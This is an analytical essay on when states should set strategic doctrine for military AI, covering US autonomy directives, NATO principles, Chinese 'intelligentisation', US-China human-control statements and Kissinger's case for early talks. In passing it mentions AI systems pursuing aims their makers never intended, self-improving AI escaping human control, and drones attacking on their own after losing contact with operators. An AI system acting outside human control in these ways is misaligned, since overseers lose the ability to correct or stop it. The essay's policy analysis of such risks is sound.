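# Should States Define Strategic Doctrine for AI Before Its Security Effects Are Fully Visible?

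## What strategic doctrine is and why its timing is disputed

Strategic doctrine is a state's stated principles on what a military capability is for, when its forces may use it, and how the state will respond if rivals use it. Governments have written doctrine for nuclear weapons, air power and cyberspace operations. They must now decide whether to write it for artificial intelligence (AI), which armed forces are adopting to sift intelligence, pick out targets, steer drones and break into computer networks. The timing is disputed because how AI will change the risk of war between major powers is still largely unknown. Any doctrine written today rests partly on guesswork, but waiting until a war or crisis has shown AI's effects may be too late, because forces, budgets and rivals' expectations will already have developed without a doctrine.

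### What counts as doctrine

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine* (2022), the manual from which the alliance derives the rest of its doctrine, provides the usual definition of doctrine as "fundamental principles by which military forces guide their actions in support of objectives". NATO treats doctrine as authoritative but requires officers to use judgement in applying it. The definition covers everything from how a platoon crosses a river to how an alliance fights a war. Strategic doctrine is at the upper end of that range, where the principles concern a capability so important that other governments plan around it.

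India's nuclear doctrine is a compact example. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, promised within weeks not to use them first, and published a short statement of principles in January 2003. Under these principles, India would keep only the smallest arsenal that could credibly deter an attack, would not use nuclear weapons first or against states that have none, and would answer a nuclear attack with massive retaliation. As an exception, it reserved the option of a nuclear reply to a major biological or chemical attack. Officials in Islamabad or Beijing can learn from the statement what India claims it will do, but not what the targets are or how an order would reach a missile crew.

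People often confuse doctrine with strategy, law or procurement plans, and the differences matter when asking when a state should define it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine* (2022) describes strategy as a combination of what a government wants (ends), how it will get it (ways) and what resources it will commit (means). An Indian strategy towards Pakistan might combine diplomacy, trade and troop deployments over ten years, and a new government could replace it without changing the nuclear doctrine. Law is an external constraint, and the British manual places both the use of force and doctrine itself under national and international law. A government can rewrite its doctrine whenever it likes, but it can only renegotiate, leave or break a treaty. Procurement plans determine what forces will own, but a decision to buy ten thousand drones doesn't determine whether a drone may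 choose its own target.

The British manual also distinguishes doctrine from a concept, which is a proposed solution to a problem for which no adequate doctrine exists. A concept should become doctrine only after it has succeeded in experiments. The UK Ministry of Defence describes doctrine as "considered thought on the best way of doing things now". By that standard, much of what people call for as AI doctrine is a concept, because nobody has tested it. However, armed forces do not always insist on the full sequence. The Canadian Forces' rules for writing doctrine allow it to appear before the government has any policy on the subject, provided the military amends it as required once a policy arrives.

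### The parts of doctrine and their timing

A state does not have to settle the whole of its doctrine on one day. Strategic doctrine has three parts:

- limits on use, meaning what the state will not do with a capability and which decisions it reserves to people;
- employment doctrine, the internal part, meaning how commanders tell their forces to use the capability;
- threats and assurances addressed to rivals, meaning what they will suffer if they act in certain ways and what they need not fear.

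Whatever the state makes public, from any of the three, is its declaratory policy.

A recent limit on military AI shows that one part of doctrine can be announced well before the others are worked out. On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, afterwards told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with "SI" (short for "super intelligence", which US officials now use for AI in general). *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, an article from the US government's international broadcaster, VOA, reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. The two governments also described it differently. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes both Bessent and the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which reported that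 Xi spoke of keeping AI "under human control" but did not mention military decisions. Bessent's own account was imprecise. He spoke of human involvement in "any" military decision, and then of forbidding autonomy for "major" military actions, without explaining which actions are major. Employment doctrine would have to define what an officer must do to count as involved and how many seconds he or she has to do it.

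Employment doctrine often exists long before a government has decided what to tell the world, because crews need instructions on the day they receive a new system. India set its limit within weeks of its nuclear tests but took more than four years to state officially how it would retaliate. The parts of a doctrine still partly depend on each other. A limit restrains nobody unless it reaches the orders of the people who operate the system, and a threat is empty if no force can carry it out.

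Threats to rivals serve deterrence, which means preventing an action by making its expected losses exceed its expected gains. NATO's definition requires a credible military capability and a clear political will to act. Assurances matter because of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. A state that automates its air defences to protect its cities may look to its neighbours as if it is preparing to attack while protected from retaliation. Strategic stability is a condition in which no major power gains by striking first or by racing to arm. Threats can support this stability if they are well chosen, but can wreck it if they are poorly understood.

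### What it would mean to see the effects

Those who want to wait for the security effects of AI to become visible could be waiting for any of three things. Engineers might demonstrate a capability in a test. Armed forces might use it in combat, with results that others can observe. Or states might change how they behave towards each other, for example by arming faster, putting forces on alert sooner, or becoming more or less willing to back down. These kinds of evidence arrive separately, so there can be plenty of one and almost none of another.

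In August 2020, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, tested a program built by Heron Systems against an experienced F-16 pilot in a flight simulator. The program won all five dogfights. The result was a clear demonstration of capability, although the program received exact data on its opponent's position, which no sensor supplies in a real fight. It gave no information about how pilotless fighters would affect relations between states, and more simulated dogfights would not provide it. A government with such aircraft might take more risks near a rival's airspace because no pilot could be killed or captured. The rival might shoot the aircraft down more readily for the same reason, and both governments might then treat the loss as minor. Or the rival might interpret their approach as the start of an attack.

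Combat falls somewhere in between. It shows what a weapon does to its targets, and sometimes how the enemy adapts. But a war between unequal opponents in one region is weak evidence of how two nuclear-armed powers would treat each other in a crisis, and both combatants have reasons to hide what worked.

Specialists have complained for years that knowledge about state behaviour is scarce. Brookings' *The implications of artificial intelligence for national security strategy*, a think-tank essay from around 2018, observed that most discussion dealt with the battlefield and far less with the strategic decisions of when, where and why to use force. It also cited the scholar Thomas Rid's warning that futurists almost always "got the speed, the scale, and the shape wrong". The essay is too old to be a guide to what AI can do, but in November 2026 Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another think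 tank, told VOA that there was still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war. That is one analyst's judgement. Liao saw the gap as a reason to do the work now, before a disaster, while others see it as a reason not to commit to anything yet.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The underlying problem is older than military AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He reasoned that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know the harm is coming while they can still change the technology. Early on, they can usually change it but do not know what to change. By the time they know, he wrote in a passage quoted in Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example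 was the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later the effects were obvious, but other technologies had come to depend on the car, so changing it meant changing many things at once. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his description of a technology that has become "so much part of the whole economics and social fabric" that controlling it is extremely difficult.

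The dilemma applies to both the capability and the doctrine, even though a government can rewrite a document faster than it can rebuild a fleet. While a state has no doctrine, its forces buy systems and train around them, and rivals respond in kind. A limit that would have been easy to adopt earlier then requires scrapping equipment and retraining units. Doctrine also becomes harder to change as officers build careers on it, allies rely on it and rivals plan around it, until an early mistake is too difficult to reverse, which critics of early doctrine call lock-in.

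Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and easily and undo it with little difficulty. Some parts of doctrine are easier to correct than others. An exercise may reveal a bad employment rule, and a commander can replace it by order. A public limit is harder to take back, because a state that drops one alarms its rivals even when it has good reasons. A deterrent threat is probably the hardest to correct, because the state may not learn that it was badly judged until a rival ignores it during a crisis, when withdrawing it looks like weakness.

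Croy objects to this remedy because making a technology easy to correct takes money and time, and someone who cannot predict the technology's effects cannot tell how much of either to spend. He argues that a less flexible course can be reasonable when a problem is pressing, and his examples include the race to the moon. He also thinks the dilemma is too stark, because reliable prediction develops gradually for many technologies and people do not have to choose between total ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late.

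The historical record partly supports him. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds that industrial democracies have contained many dangers that would be uncontrollable if the dilemma held in its extreme form. In civil aviation and nuclear power, for instance, engineers and regulators added redundant safeguards without fully understanding how an accident might unfold. The article argues that control has been hardest where the danger depends on how people and governments react to a technology, and where one name covers a loose collection of capabilities, a category in which it includes AI. Both difficulties apply to military AI, where the question is how governments will react. The successes the article describes also come mostly from domestic environmental and safety regulation, where an authority can compel obedience, and no such authority exists over Washington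 and Beijing.

Economists and strategists class AI as a general-purpose technology that, like electricity, changes many activities, rather than as a single weapon. A doctrine "for AI" therefore has to cover, or choose among, software that sorts satellite photographs, drones that select targets, and a possible future superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. There may be ample test results or combat experience for one of these and none for another.

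### Five answers and the questions that divide them

The main answers to the question of timing are these:

1. Settle doctrine with rivals before a crisis, as Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, urged.
2. Declare a deterrence doctrine before superintelligence exists, so that any state bidding for sole control of it expects rivals to sabotage the attempt.
3. Adopt AI quickly and let doctrine follow from use.
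4. Wait until the effects are clearer, because early doctrine may fix errors in place.
5. Adopt a provisional doctrine now, with set dates or events that trigger its revision.

A state could combine some of these positions, for example by negotiating limits with a rival while waiting for experience before it writes employment doctrine. Their supporters still disagree on three questions. The first is whether a state can know the security effects early enough to write sound doctrine. The second is whether hesitation lowers the risk of conflict by leaving time to think and talk, or raises it by leaving rivals to guess. The third is what happened with nuclear weapons, aircraft and cyber operations, when some states fixed their doctrine early and others late.

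## What states have already declared about military AI

Governments began publishing doctrine for military AI in 2012, so some have already acted before its security effects are fully visible. Their statements range from binding internal orders to an official's remarks on television, and the governments knew very different amounts about what AI does in war when they made them.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

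The oldest text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which officials usually call Directive 3000.09. The department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets a person has selected. It required both to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

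It then set out a procedure for putting that phrase into practice. Two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before forces received it. They had to make sure, for example, that the weapon would complete an attack within the time its commander intended, and would otherwise break off or request instructions. This senior review was not required for semi-autonomous weapons, jammers and other non-lethal systems aimed at equipment, or supervised defences of crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided the defences did not target people. If there was an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense could waive the requirements, except for the legal review.

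The directive's drafters had some combat evidence, but only about a narrow class of weapon. Navy ships with the Aegis system and the army's Patriot batteries had automatic modes for shooting down missiles and aircraft, and Patriots had destroyed two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The drafters could know little about deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data and underlies most of the AI that armed forces now adopt. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the directive, dates the start of the deep learning revolution to 2012, the year the directive came out (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023).

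In 2012, officials in Washington anticipated at least one problem without needing combat data on AI. They saw that a broken radio link would create pressure to let a weapon choose its own targets. Under the rules they issued that year, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft or vehicle must not choose new targets if it loses contact with its operator. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, a Ukrainian drone developer said in June 2026 that ten drones had lost their communications link, relied on onboard AI to find and attack targets, and reportedly killed Russian soldiers. The account is the developer's own, and the American rule does not bind Ukraine.

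The Department of Defense reissued its directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in January 2023, and Scharre's commentary finds that the new version tightened some rules and loosened others. A weapon must now keep its attacks within a set area as well as a set time. A weapon that has already passed review must be reviewed again if its software, mission, targets or surroundings change substantially. Designers must also use technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain, a requirement Scharre connects to the opacity of deep neural networks. Testing requirements are looser. In 2012 testing had to "ensure" that a weapon worked as intended, but now it only has to "provide sufficient confidence" that it does. Forces may also put a supervised automatic defence on an uncrewed vessel without the senior approval they previously needed. DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology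 programme, reported that a Pentagon official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change".

The department did not define "appropriate levels of human judgment" in either version. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to add clarity, and the Arms Control Association also noted the omission. One argument for leaving the phrase loose is that a ship's crew facing twenty incoming missiles cannot deliberate over each one, while an officer ordering a strike on a building usually can. The phrase is also compatible with nearly any machine, which helps to explain why the core of the directive lasted through a decade in which the technology changed almost completely. By 2023 the department also had a diplomatic reason to keep it. Scharre describes the phrase as a centrepiece of the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, and says that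 changing it would have been very significant.

The directive's scope may matter more than its wording. It does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons, and the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. Software that finds and ranks targets for a person to approve would therefore normally not need the senior review. The 2012 version focused on machines that fire weapons, but AI has since spread quickly in this advisory role. US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its operation against Iran in early 2026, a pace that Homeland Security News Wire attributes partly to AI-assisted systems.

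President Trump ordered another revision on 5 June 2026. His National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 gave the department 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026). It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline. Trump settled little about weapons, though he asked for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, observed that the president had deferred the weapons rules while making commanders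 and agency heads accountable for AI.

### Principles among allies

Most other Western doctrine consists of general principles for all military AI. The Pentagon adopted five in February 2020: its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means staff understand how a system was built and can audit it. "Governable" means people can switch a system off when it behaves in unintended ways. In October 2021, NATO's defence ministers adopted the alliance's first AI strategy, which lists six similar principles and makes lawfulness a separate one. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey et al., 2025) finds comparable principles in British and Indian documents from 2022 and 2024.

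NATO's ministers wrote their list of principles before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and before the public had chatbots built on large language models. The alliance revised the strategy in July 2024, after both, and kept the same six principles. This could be evidence that the principles were sound, or that they were too general for any event to require changing them. An alliance of more than thirty governments also has reason to keep its principles general, because each member decides what its own forces may do. A Polish and a Spanish commander could both comply with "governability" while disagreeing about whether a drone should attack after losing its communications link.

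The United States took the same approach with a wider group of states in 2023 through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in February and revised in November. Governments that endorse it agree to review the legality of their systems, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, test systems, train their users and keep the ability to deactivate them. The declaration has no legal force. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, but China and Russia had not. The February version also called for human control over all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use. The State Department removed that line, the text's most specific limit, from the November version, which a larger group of states endorsed.

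There is a little evidence on how far such principles shape what engineers build. In 2021 the Pentagon turned its principles into six tenets for projects to follow. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most had taken at least first steps to apply the tenets. Four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The Pentagon had authorised ten posts in the office that helps staff learn the guidelines but had filled only three by February. The survey covered only ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of them at an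 early stage. Even so, the responses are consistent with the GAO review director's description of the tenets as a memo rather than a department instruction.

### The October 2024 memorandum

In October 2024 President Joe Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, presented it to officers at the National War College as the country's first strategy for using AI in national security and managing its risks. He reminded them that Dwight Eisenhower had wanted a college that would "develop doctrine rather than to accept and follow prescribed doctrine".

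Much of the memorandum concerned the supply of AI technology. Biden told agencies to start using advanced commercial models soon after their release, share computing resources, secure the supply of chips and protect American AI firms from espionage. He also ordered a framework of risk commitments for all national security agencies, with requirements that included human oversight and avoiding harmful bias. In that framework, released the same day, the administration barred agencies from using AI to remove people from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

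Sullivan told the officers that an AI application officials were working on that day could look fundamentally different six weeks later. Some experts he had consulted expected AI to improve itself at an accelerating rate within the decade, and others thought progress had already levelled off or soon would. He wanted a policy that would hold up anywhere in that range, rather than waiting to see who was right, and he promised to update the risk framework regularly as new capabilities and legal problems appeared.

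He also rejected the idea that limits would slow the armed forces down. He argued that people hesitate to use systems they do not trust, and that early railways ran faster once they had safety standards. The comparison is plausible for reliability testing, because commanders want systems that work, but weaker for bans on effective uses, where a government gives up a military advantage in return for something else.

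Rivals could learn little from the memorandum about how the United States would respond to their use of AI. Sullivan warned that competitors might deploy AI sooner and gain an advantage over American forces, and he called for faster American deployment. He announced no threat and did not describe what the United States would treat as a dangerous use of AI by another state. The policy also proved easy to reverse. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Trump rescinded and replaced it, along with the associated guidance, in June 2026, less than twenty months after it was issued.

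### China's "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese military writers approach AI mainly by asking what kind of war is coming. They describe modernisation as a series of stages. Mechanisation brought tanks, ships and aircraft, and "informatisation" connected those forces through sensors and networks. In the next stage, "intelligentisation", AI takes over more of the work of interpreting information, planning and controlling uncrewed forces. The Chinese government issued a national AI plan in July 2017 that covered security as well as the economy, and its 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. In 2020, according to Mishra and colleagues, the government officially affirmed intelligentisation as the third initiative in Xi Jinping's programme to modernise the People's Liberation Army (PLA) by 2035.

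These texts set a direction for investment and training. They are closer to strategy and concepts than to doctrine, as the British manual distinguishes them, because a forecast that AI will dominate future wars gives an officer no guidance on when to let it fire. Chinese authors also had less direct evidence than American ones. The PLA last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, so its writers have had to learn from exercises, simulations and other countries' wars.

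China has described limits on military AI only in general terms. Its position paper on the subject, presented at the United Nations around the turn of 2022, called for safe and controllable use and for states to put the shared interests of humanity above their own uses of AI. Mishra and colleagues judge that, unlike the United States, Britain and India, China had not formalised principles for its own forces by late 2025. It may have internal rules that outsiders cannot see, since the PLA does not publish its operational regulations. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the PLA has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He argued that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever AI recommends.

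### What Washington and Beijing have said together

Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to open talks on AI risk, and officials met in Geneva the following May. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) argues for early and sustained talks. He concedes that the Geneva meeting produced no significant results, although the two sides identified risks that needed more work.

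The first substantive joint statement came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan reports that this took more than a year to negotiate, even though hardly anyone would argue the opposite. Chinese officials were sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing meant that Beijing would depart from Moscow's position. Sullivan has an interest in presenting the statement as an achievement, but his account also shows how hard it can be to agree on even one uncontroversial limit.

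The two presidents had no experience of AI in a nuclear crisis, but the size of the possible loss and the false alarms of the Cold War gave them enough reason to set this limit. Their statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not address software used to detect incoming missiles, or AI that helps conventional forces find a rival's missile launchers. A leader could therefore keep full control over the decision and still base it on a machine's mistake.

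After Xi's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a regular US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The channel is a confidence-building measure, which lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its forces. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would have to report to the other. If, for example, American engineers found a Chinese AI agent inside a port's computer network, Washington would still have to decide whether to report an accident or respond to an attack. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote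 that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

The Shenzhen understanding of 19 November 2026 is much broader than the nuclear statement but much less well documented. It rests on Bessent's account, and VOA did not find it in any written statement. Xinhua's wording, as Rediff quotes it, also commits Beijing to less. Xi spoke of the two countries working together to keep AI under human control. That describes a goal for future cooperation, and it could apply to a company's chatbot as well as to a missile battery.

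The two accounts also use different standards, since Bessent's refers to involvement and Xinhua's to control. An officer who approves a list of fifty targets in a minute is involved in the decision, but few people would say the officer controls it. Beijing could accept the Chinese wording and deny having accepted any rule about weapons, and Washington has no agreed text to cite in response. In 2024, diplomats needed more than a year to agree on one written sentence about one decision. The leaders could cover almost every military use of AI quickly in 2026 partly because nobody had to agree on the wording.

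### Which parts of doctrine came early

States began by declaring limits on use, and they have been most definite about the limits that constrain them least. No government wants software to start a nuclear war, so promising not to allow it gives up no capability that its forces are asking for. The 2012 American directive was also definite, but mainly about who must approve a weapon. A government can decide that before it knows what the weapon will be able to do, whereas the right amount of human judgement depends on the weapon and the situation.

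Limits on weapons that forces do want have stayed vague or been weakened in negotiation. In September 2026, the American and Russian delegations secured changes to draft UN rules on autonomous weapons that removed a requirement for a person to verify an AI-selected target before a strike, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026), which relays *Washington Post* reporting. Two months later, Bessent described an agreement to keep people involved in any military decision. The administration's two positions are consistent only if being "involved" requires less than checking each target.

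Doctrine for using military AI has developed largely out of public view, and US doctrine now contemplates more autonomy than the country's public limits suggest. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine forecasts a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and states that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A spokesperson for the Joint Staff said the revision drew on exercises, wargames and a forecast of the security environment, so its evidence came at least partly from tests and judgement. Bloomberg could not establish whether the revision also reflected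 the war with Iran.

The passage on autonomy describes a possible future and does not authorize the use of such systems today. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. But units train and buy equipment for the future their doctrine describes, particularly in a department whose leaders declared in January 2026 that it would become an "AI-first" force. If the revised Directive 3000.09 sets stricter limits than the targeting doctrine assumes, units will have to change their training and purchasing plans.

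States have made almost no threats or assurances to rivals about military AI. The 2024 nuclear statement is an assurance, and so is the Shenzhen understanding, if both governments stand by it. None of the texts contains a deterrent threat specific to AI. Governments may think they don't need one, because they can respond to the damage an attack does, whatever software carried it out. NATO has held since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its collective defence clause, and an attack planned by AI would presumably count. That reasoning does not cover cases in which AI creates a danger before any damage occurs, such as an automated system that tracks a rival's missile submarines or a project to build superintelligence. Chinese planners have to infer how Washington would react to either from US doctrine written for other weapons.

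## The case for settling doctrine with rivals before a crisis

Henry Kissinger spent his last years warning about the position American and Chinese planners are now in, where each side has to guess how the other would respond to its military AI. He made his case most fully in *The Age of AI* (2021), written with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist. They wanted rival governments to explain their doctrines to each other and agree on some limits before a crisis.

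### The argument of *The Age of AI*

The argument starts from the difficulty of seeing what AI a rival has. Cold War analysts could locate and count missile silos, bombers and warheads. Gardels, in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, contrasts these with civilian networks that an attacker can turn into weapons and use from an untraceable address. Kissinger and his co-authors wrote, in a passage Gizmodo quotes, that even a state using an AI-designed weapon "may not know exactly how powerful it is". They added that an AI flying an aircraft may not respond to the signals and feints that work on human pilots.

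This opacity encourages each side to plan for the worst. A government that can count its enemy's missiles can estimate how many of its own would survive an attack, and can stop building when it has enough. With AI, a government can't tell how large a lead would make it safe, or how far it could fall behind before it was in danger, so it has reason to pursue every advantage. Its rival sees the build-up and does the same. Gardels compares this with the period before the First World War, when, according to some historians, uncertainty about the balance of power allowed a minor event to start a general war.

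Once a crisis begins, rivals have no time to make up for failing to discuss doctrine earlier. Kissinger told CBS in May 2023 that AI's speed would make it "problematical in crisis situations" (Fortune, 2023). In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), Schmidt gave the example of a cyberwar too fast for people to make the decisions. Officials who had never discussed automated attacks with their counterparts would have to interpret one within minutes or hours, when they had most reason to distrust anything the other side told them. The three authors therefore concluded that by then "it will be too late to begin discussing these issues".

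The point about time is persuasive for anything that needs technical explanation or practice, such as telling a malfunction from an attack, but less so for simple messages, since a president can state a red line by telephone in the middle of a crisis. The point about owners who don't understand their own weapons partly weakens the case for settling doctrine early. A Chinese general could explain truthfully when his drones may fire, and the drones could still do something else. Comparing doctrines helps each side understand the other's intentions, but it helps much less with weapons that behave in ways neither side expects.

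Schmidt recommends that rivals settle doctrine before a crisis, but he acknowledged that the Cold War did not happen that way. He credited Kissinger, whose book on nuclear doctrine appeared in 1957, and his colleagues with the ideas that kept the peace. He noted that they developed these ideas after Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the first Soviet bomb, "after a tragedy, as opposed to before a tragedy". The Cold War is therefore good evidence that bitter rivals can reach shared understandings, but weaker evidence that they can do so before they have seen what a weapon does.

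### What they asked governments to do

The main proposals in the book, as Gardels quotes and summarises them, are:

- leaders of rival states should be ready to talk regularly;
- the leading AI and cyber powers should work out where their doctrines correspond, so that each understands the other's motives and red lines;
- nuclear states should review their fail-safes, the safeguards against a mistaken or unauthorised launch, with cyberattacks on command and early-warning systems in mind;
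- rivals should agree on ways to lengthen decision time when tension is high;
- people should keep final responsibility for whether to deploy advanced weapons, even where forces automate their defences;
- the major AI powers should use diplomacy and the threat of force to stop others acquiring the most destructive applications.

These proposals mostly concern limits on use and what a state tells its rivals. They leave employment doctrine largely to each government, apart from the rule on human responsibility.

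The most distinctive proposal is that adversaries make longer decision time a shared goal and negotiate how to achieve it. Suppose a duty officer sees a software warning that missiles will land in fifteen minutes. A government has more time to think if its own missiles would survive the attack, because it doesn't have to launch them on the strength of the warning. It could also agree with its rival to keep certain launchers or ships further away. Automated defences would need an exception, so negotiators would have to separate the decisions that a machine must make in seconds from those, such as retaliation, that can wait.

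The authors opposed halting US development of military AI. Gizmodo quotes their warning that a halt by America and its allies would lead to "a less balanced world". They wanted the major powers to keep competing "within a framework of verifiable limits". Schmidt also said at the Council on Foreign Relations that, for national security, the United States should be first to build AI with human-like general intelligence. A Chinese official who heard both messages could reasonably suspect that the talks were meant to slow China down.

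### How the case changed after 2021

*The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), by Kissinger and the Harvard government professor Graham Allison, called for restraints before states built AI into their security structures. They equated that moment with machines beginning to set their own objectives, which some experts then expected within five years. They also saw a brief opportunity for diplomacy, because only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing power to train the most advanced models. They conceded that nobody could answer the main questions about AI's effects with confidence, but argued that leaders should still act and revise their decisions repeatedly as they learned more. This is close to supporting a provisional doctrine, although they didn't specify dates or events that would prompt revisions.

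Kissinger and Allison also proposed a faster procedure than the one that had produced the nuclear treaties, because they thought AI was advancing too quickly for lengthy negotiations. They suggested that Biden and Xi talk privately, perhaps around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November, about how each judged the risks and what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses. American and Chinese scientists would then advise on the next round, and an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants could come later. They rejected both a pause in AI development and control by a global body, arguing that great powers do not give up a technology that a competitor might use to threaten their survival. They cited the American plan of 1946 to place atomic weapons under a United Nations authority, which the Soviet Union refused.

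Biden and Xi agreed to talks in San Francisco, but the nuclear statement took another year. A leaders' meeting can start the process quickly, but the remaining steps may still be slow.

In *The National Insecurity of AI* (2024), Allison was even franker, concluding after a week of discussions with former officials and business leaders that nobody knew how likely the gravest risks were or what to do about them. He didn't think this justified waiting, because American and Soviet officials had also begun talking about a technology that neither side understood. But he doubted that Washington could do much to limit AI's advance over the next decade unless a catastrophic failure came first, since private companies decide which models to train and what to reveal about them. This is a serious concession, because a president can't promise Beijing much about laboratories he doesn't control, although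 he can still bind his own armed forces.

Kissinger's posthumous last book, *Genesis* (2024), written with Schmidt and former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, called for a negotiating process between Washington and Beijing comparable to the one the United States had kept open with Moscow. Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024) summarises a discussion of the book in which Schmidt argued that an AI lead of only a few months could grow quickly. Allison warned in the same discussion that a country that feared being left permanently behind might start a conflict. This would be a preventive attack, made because the attacker expects to be weaker later. If he is right, the two governments need to talk before either pulls clearly ahead, which could happen without a military crisis as a warning.

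Schmidt and Allison also wanted strict human control over AI that improves itself, and an international ban on weapons that make their own decisions. Yet they thought the war in Ukraine showed that countries urgently needed to rebuild their defences around autonomous systems. These positions are compatible only if negotiators can specify how much a weapon may do alone. American officials left that limit open when they required "appropriate" human judgement.

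Kissinger and Allison had argued that AI was moving too fast for long negotiations. Sullivan, who had been through one, argued in his January 2026 article for beginning immediately because he expected progress to be slow whatever anyone wanted. He pointed out that the export controls, testing schemes and verification rules of the nuclear age took years to devise. Both arguments have force, but together they limit what early talks can usefully cover. If a text takes two years to negotiate and AI changes within months, rules about particular systems will be out of date by the time it is signed. Rules about who must authorise an attack, or whom to call after an accident, should last longer.

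Sullivan also widened the agenda to include terrorists who use AI to make new biological weapons, automated trading that crashes a market, and AI systems that pursue aims their makers never intended. Washington and Beijing have a common interest in preventing all of these, so they are promising subjects for a first agreement. However, neither government would learn from such an agreement how the other's forces would use AI in a confrontation over Taiwan. Sullivan valued unofficial talks between academics and business leaders but insisted that they could not replace contact between governments.

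### Why early limits can be easier to agree

The statesmen rely mainly on the nuclear precedent. Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre drew on a wider set of weapons in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They found that states can sometimes ban a weapon more easily before their forces have integrated it and come to rely on it for defence. States have agreed in advance not to use blinding lasers, place nuclear weapons on the seabed or in space, or build military bases on the moon. Lamberth and Scharre expected limits on AI to become harder to negotiate, too, once forces have adopted a system or used it in battle.

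Timing is only one influence on success. Lamberth and Scharre group the other conditions under two headings:

- **Desirability.** States weigh a weapon's military value against how inhumane, indiscriminate or destabilising they think it is.
- **Feasibility.** States need a clear rule, enough control over their own forces to obey it, a way to check on others, and as few necessary participants as possible.

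Reciprocity matters more than whether an agreement is legally binding. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that when one side violated the rules, this almost always led the other to do the same. On this evidence, the main use of an early agreement is to define restraint clearly enough that each side can recognise when the other is exercising it.

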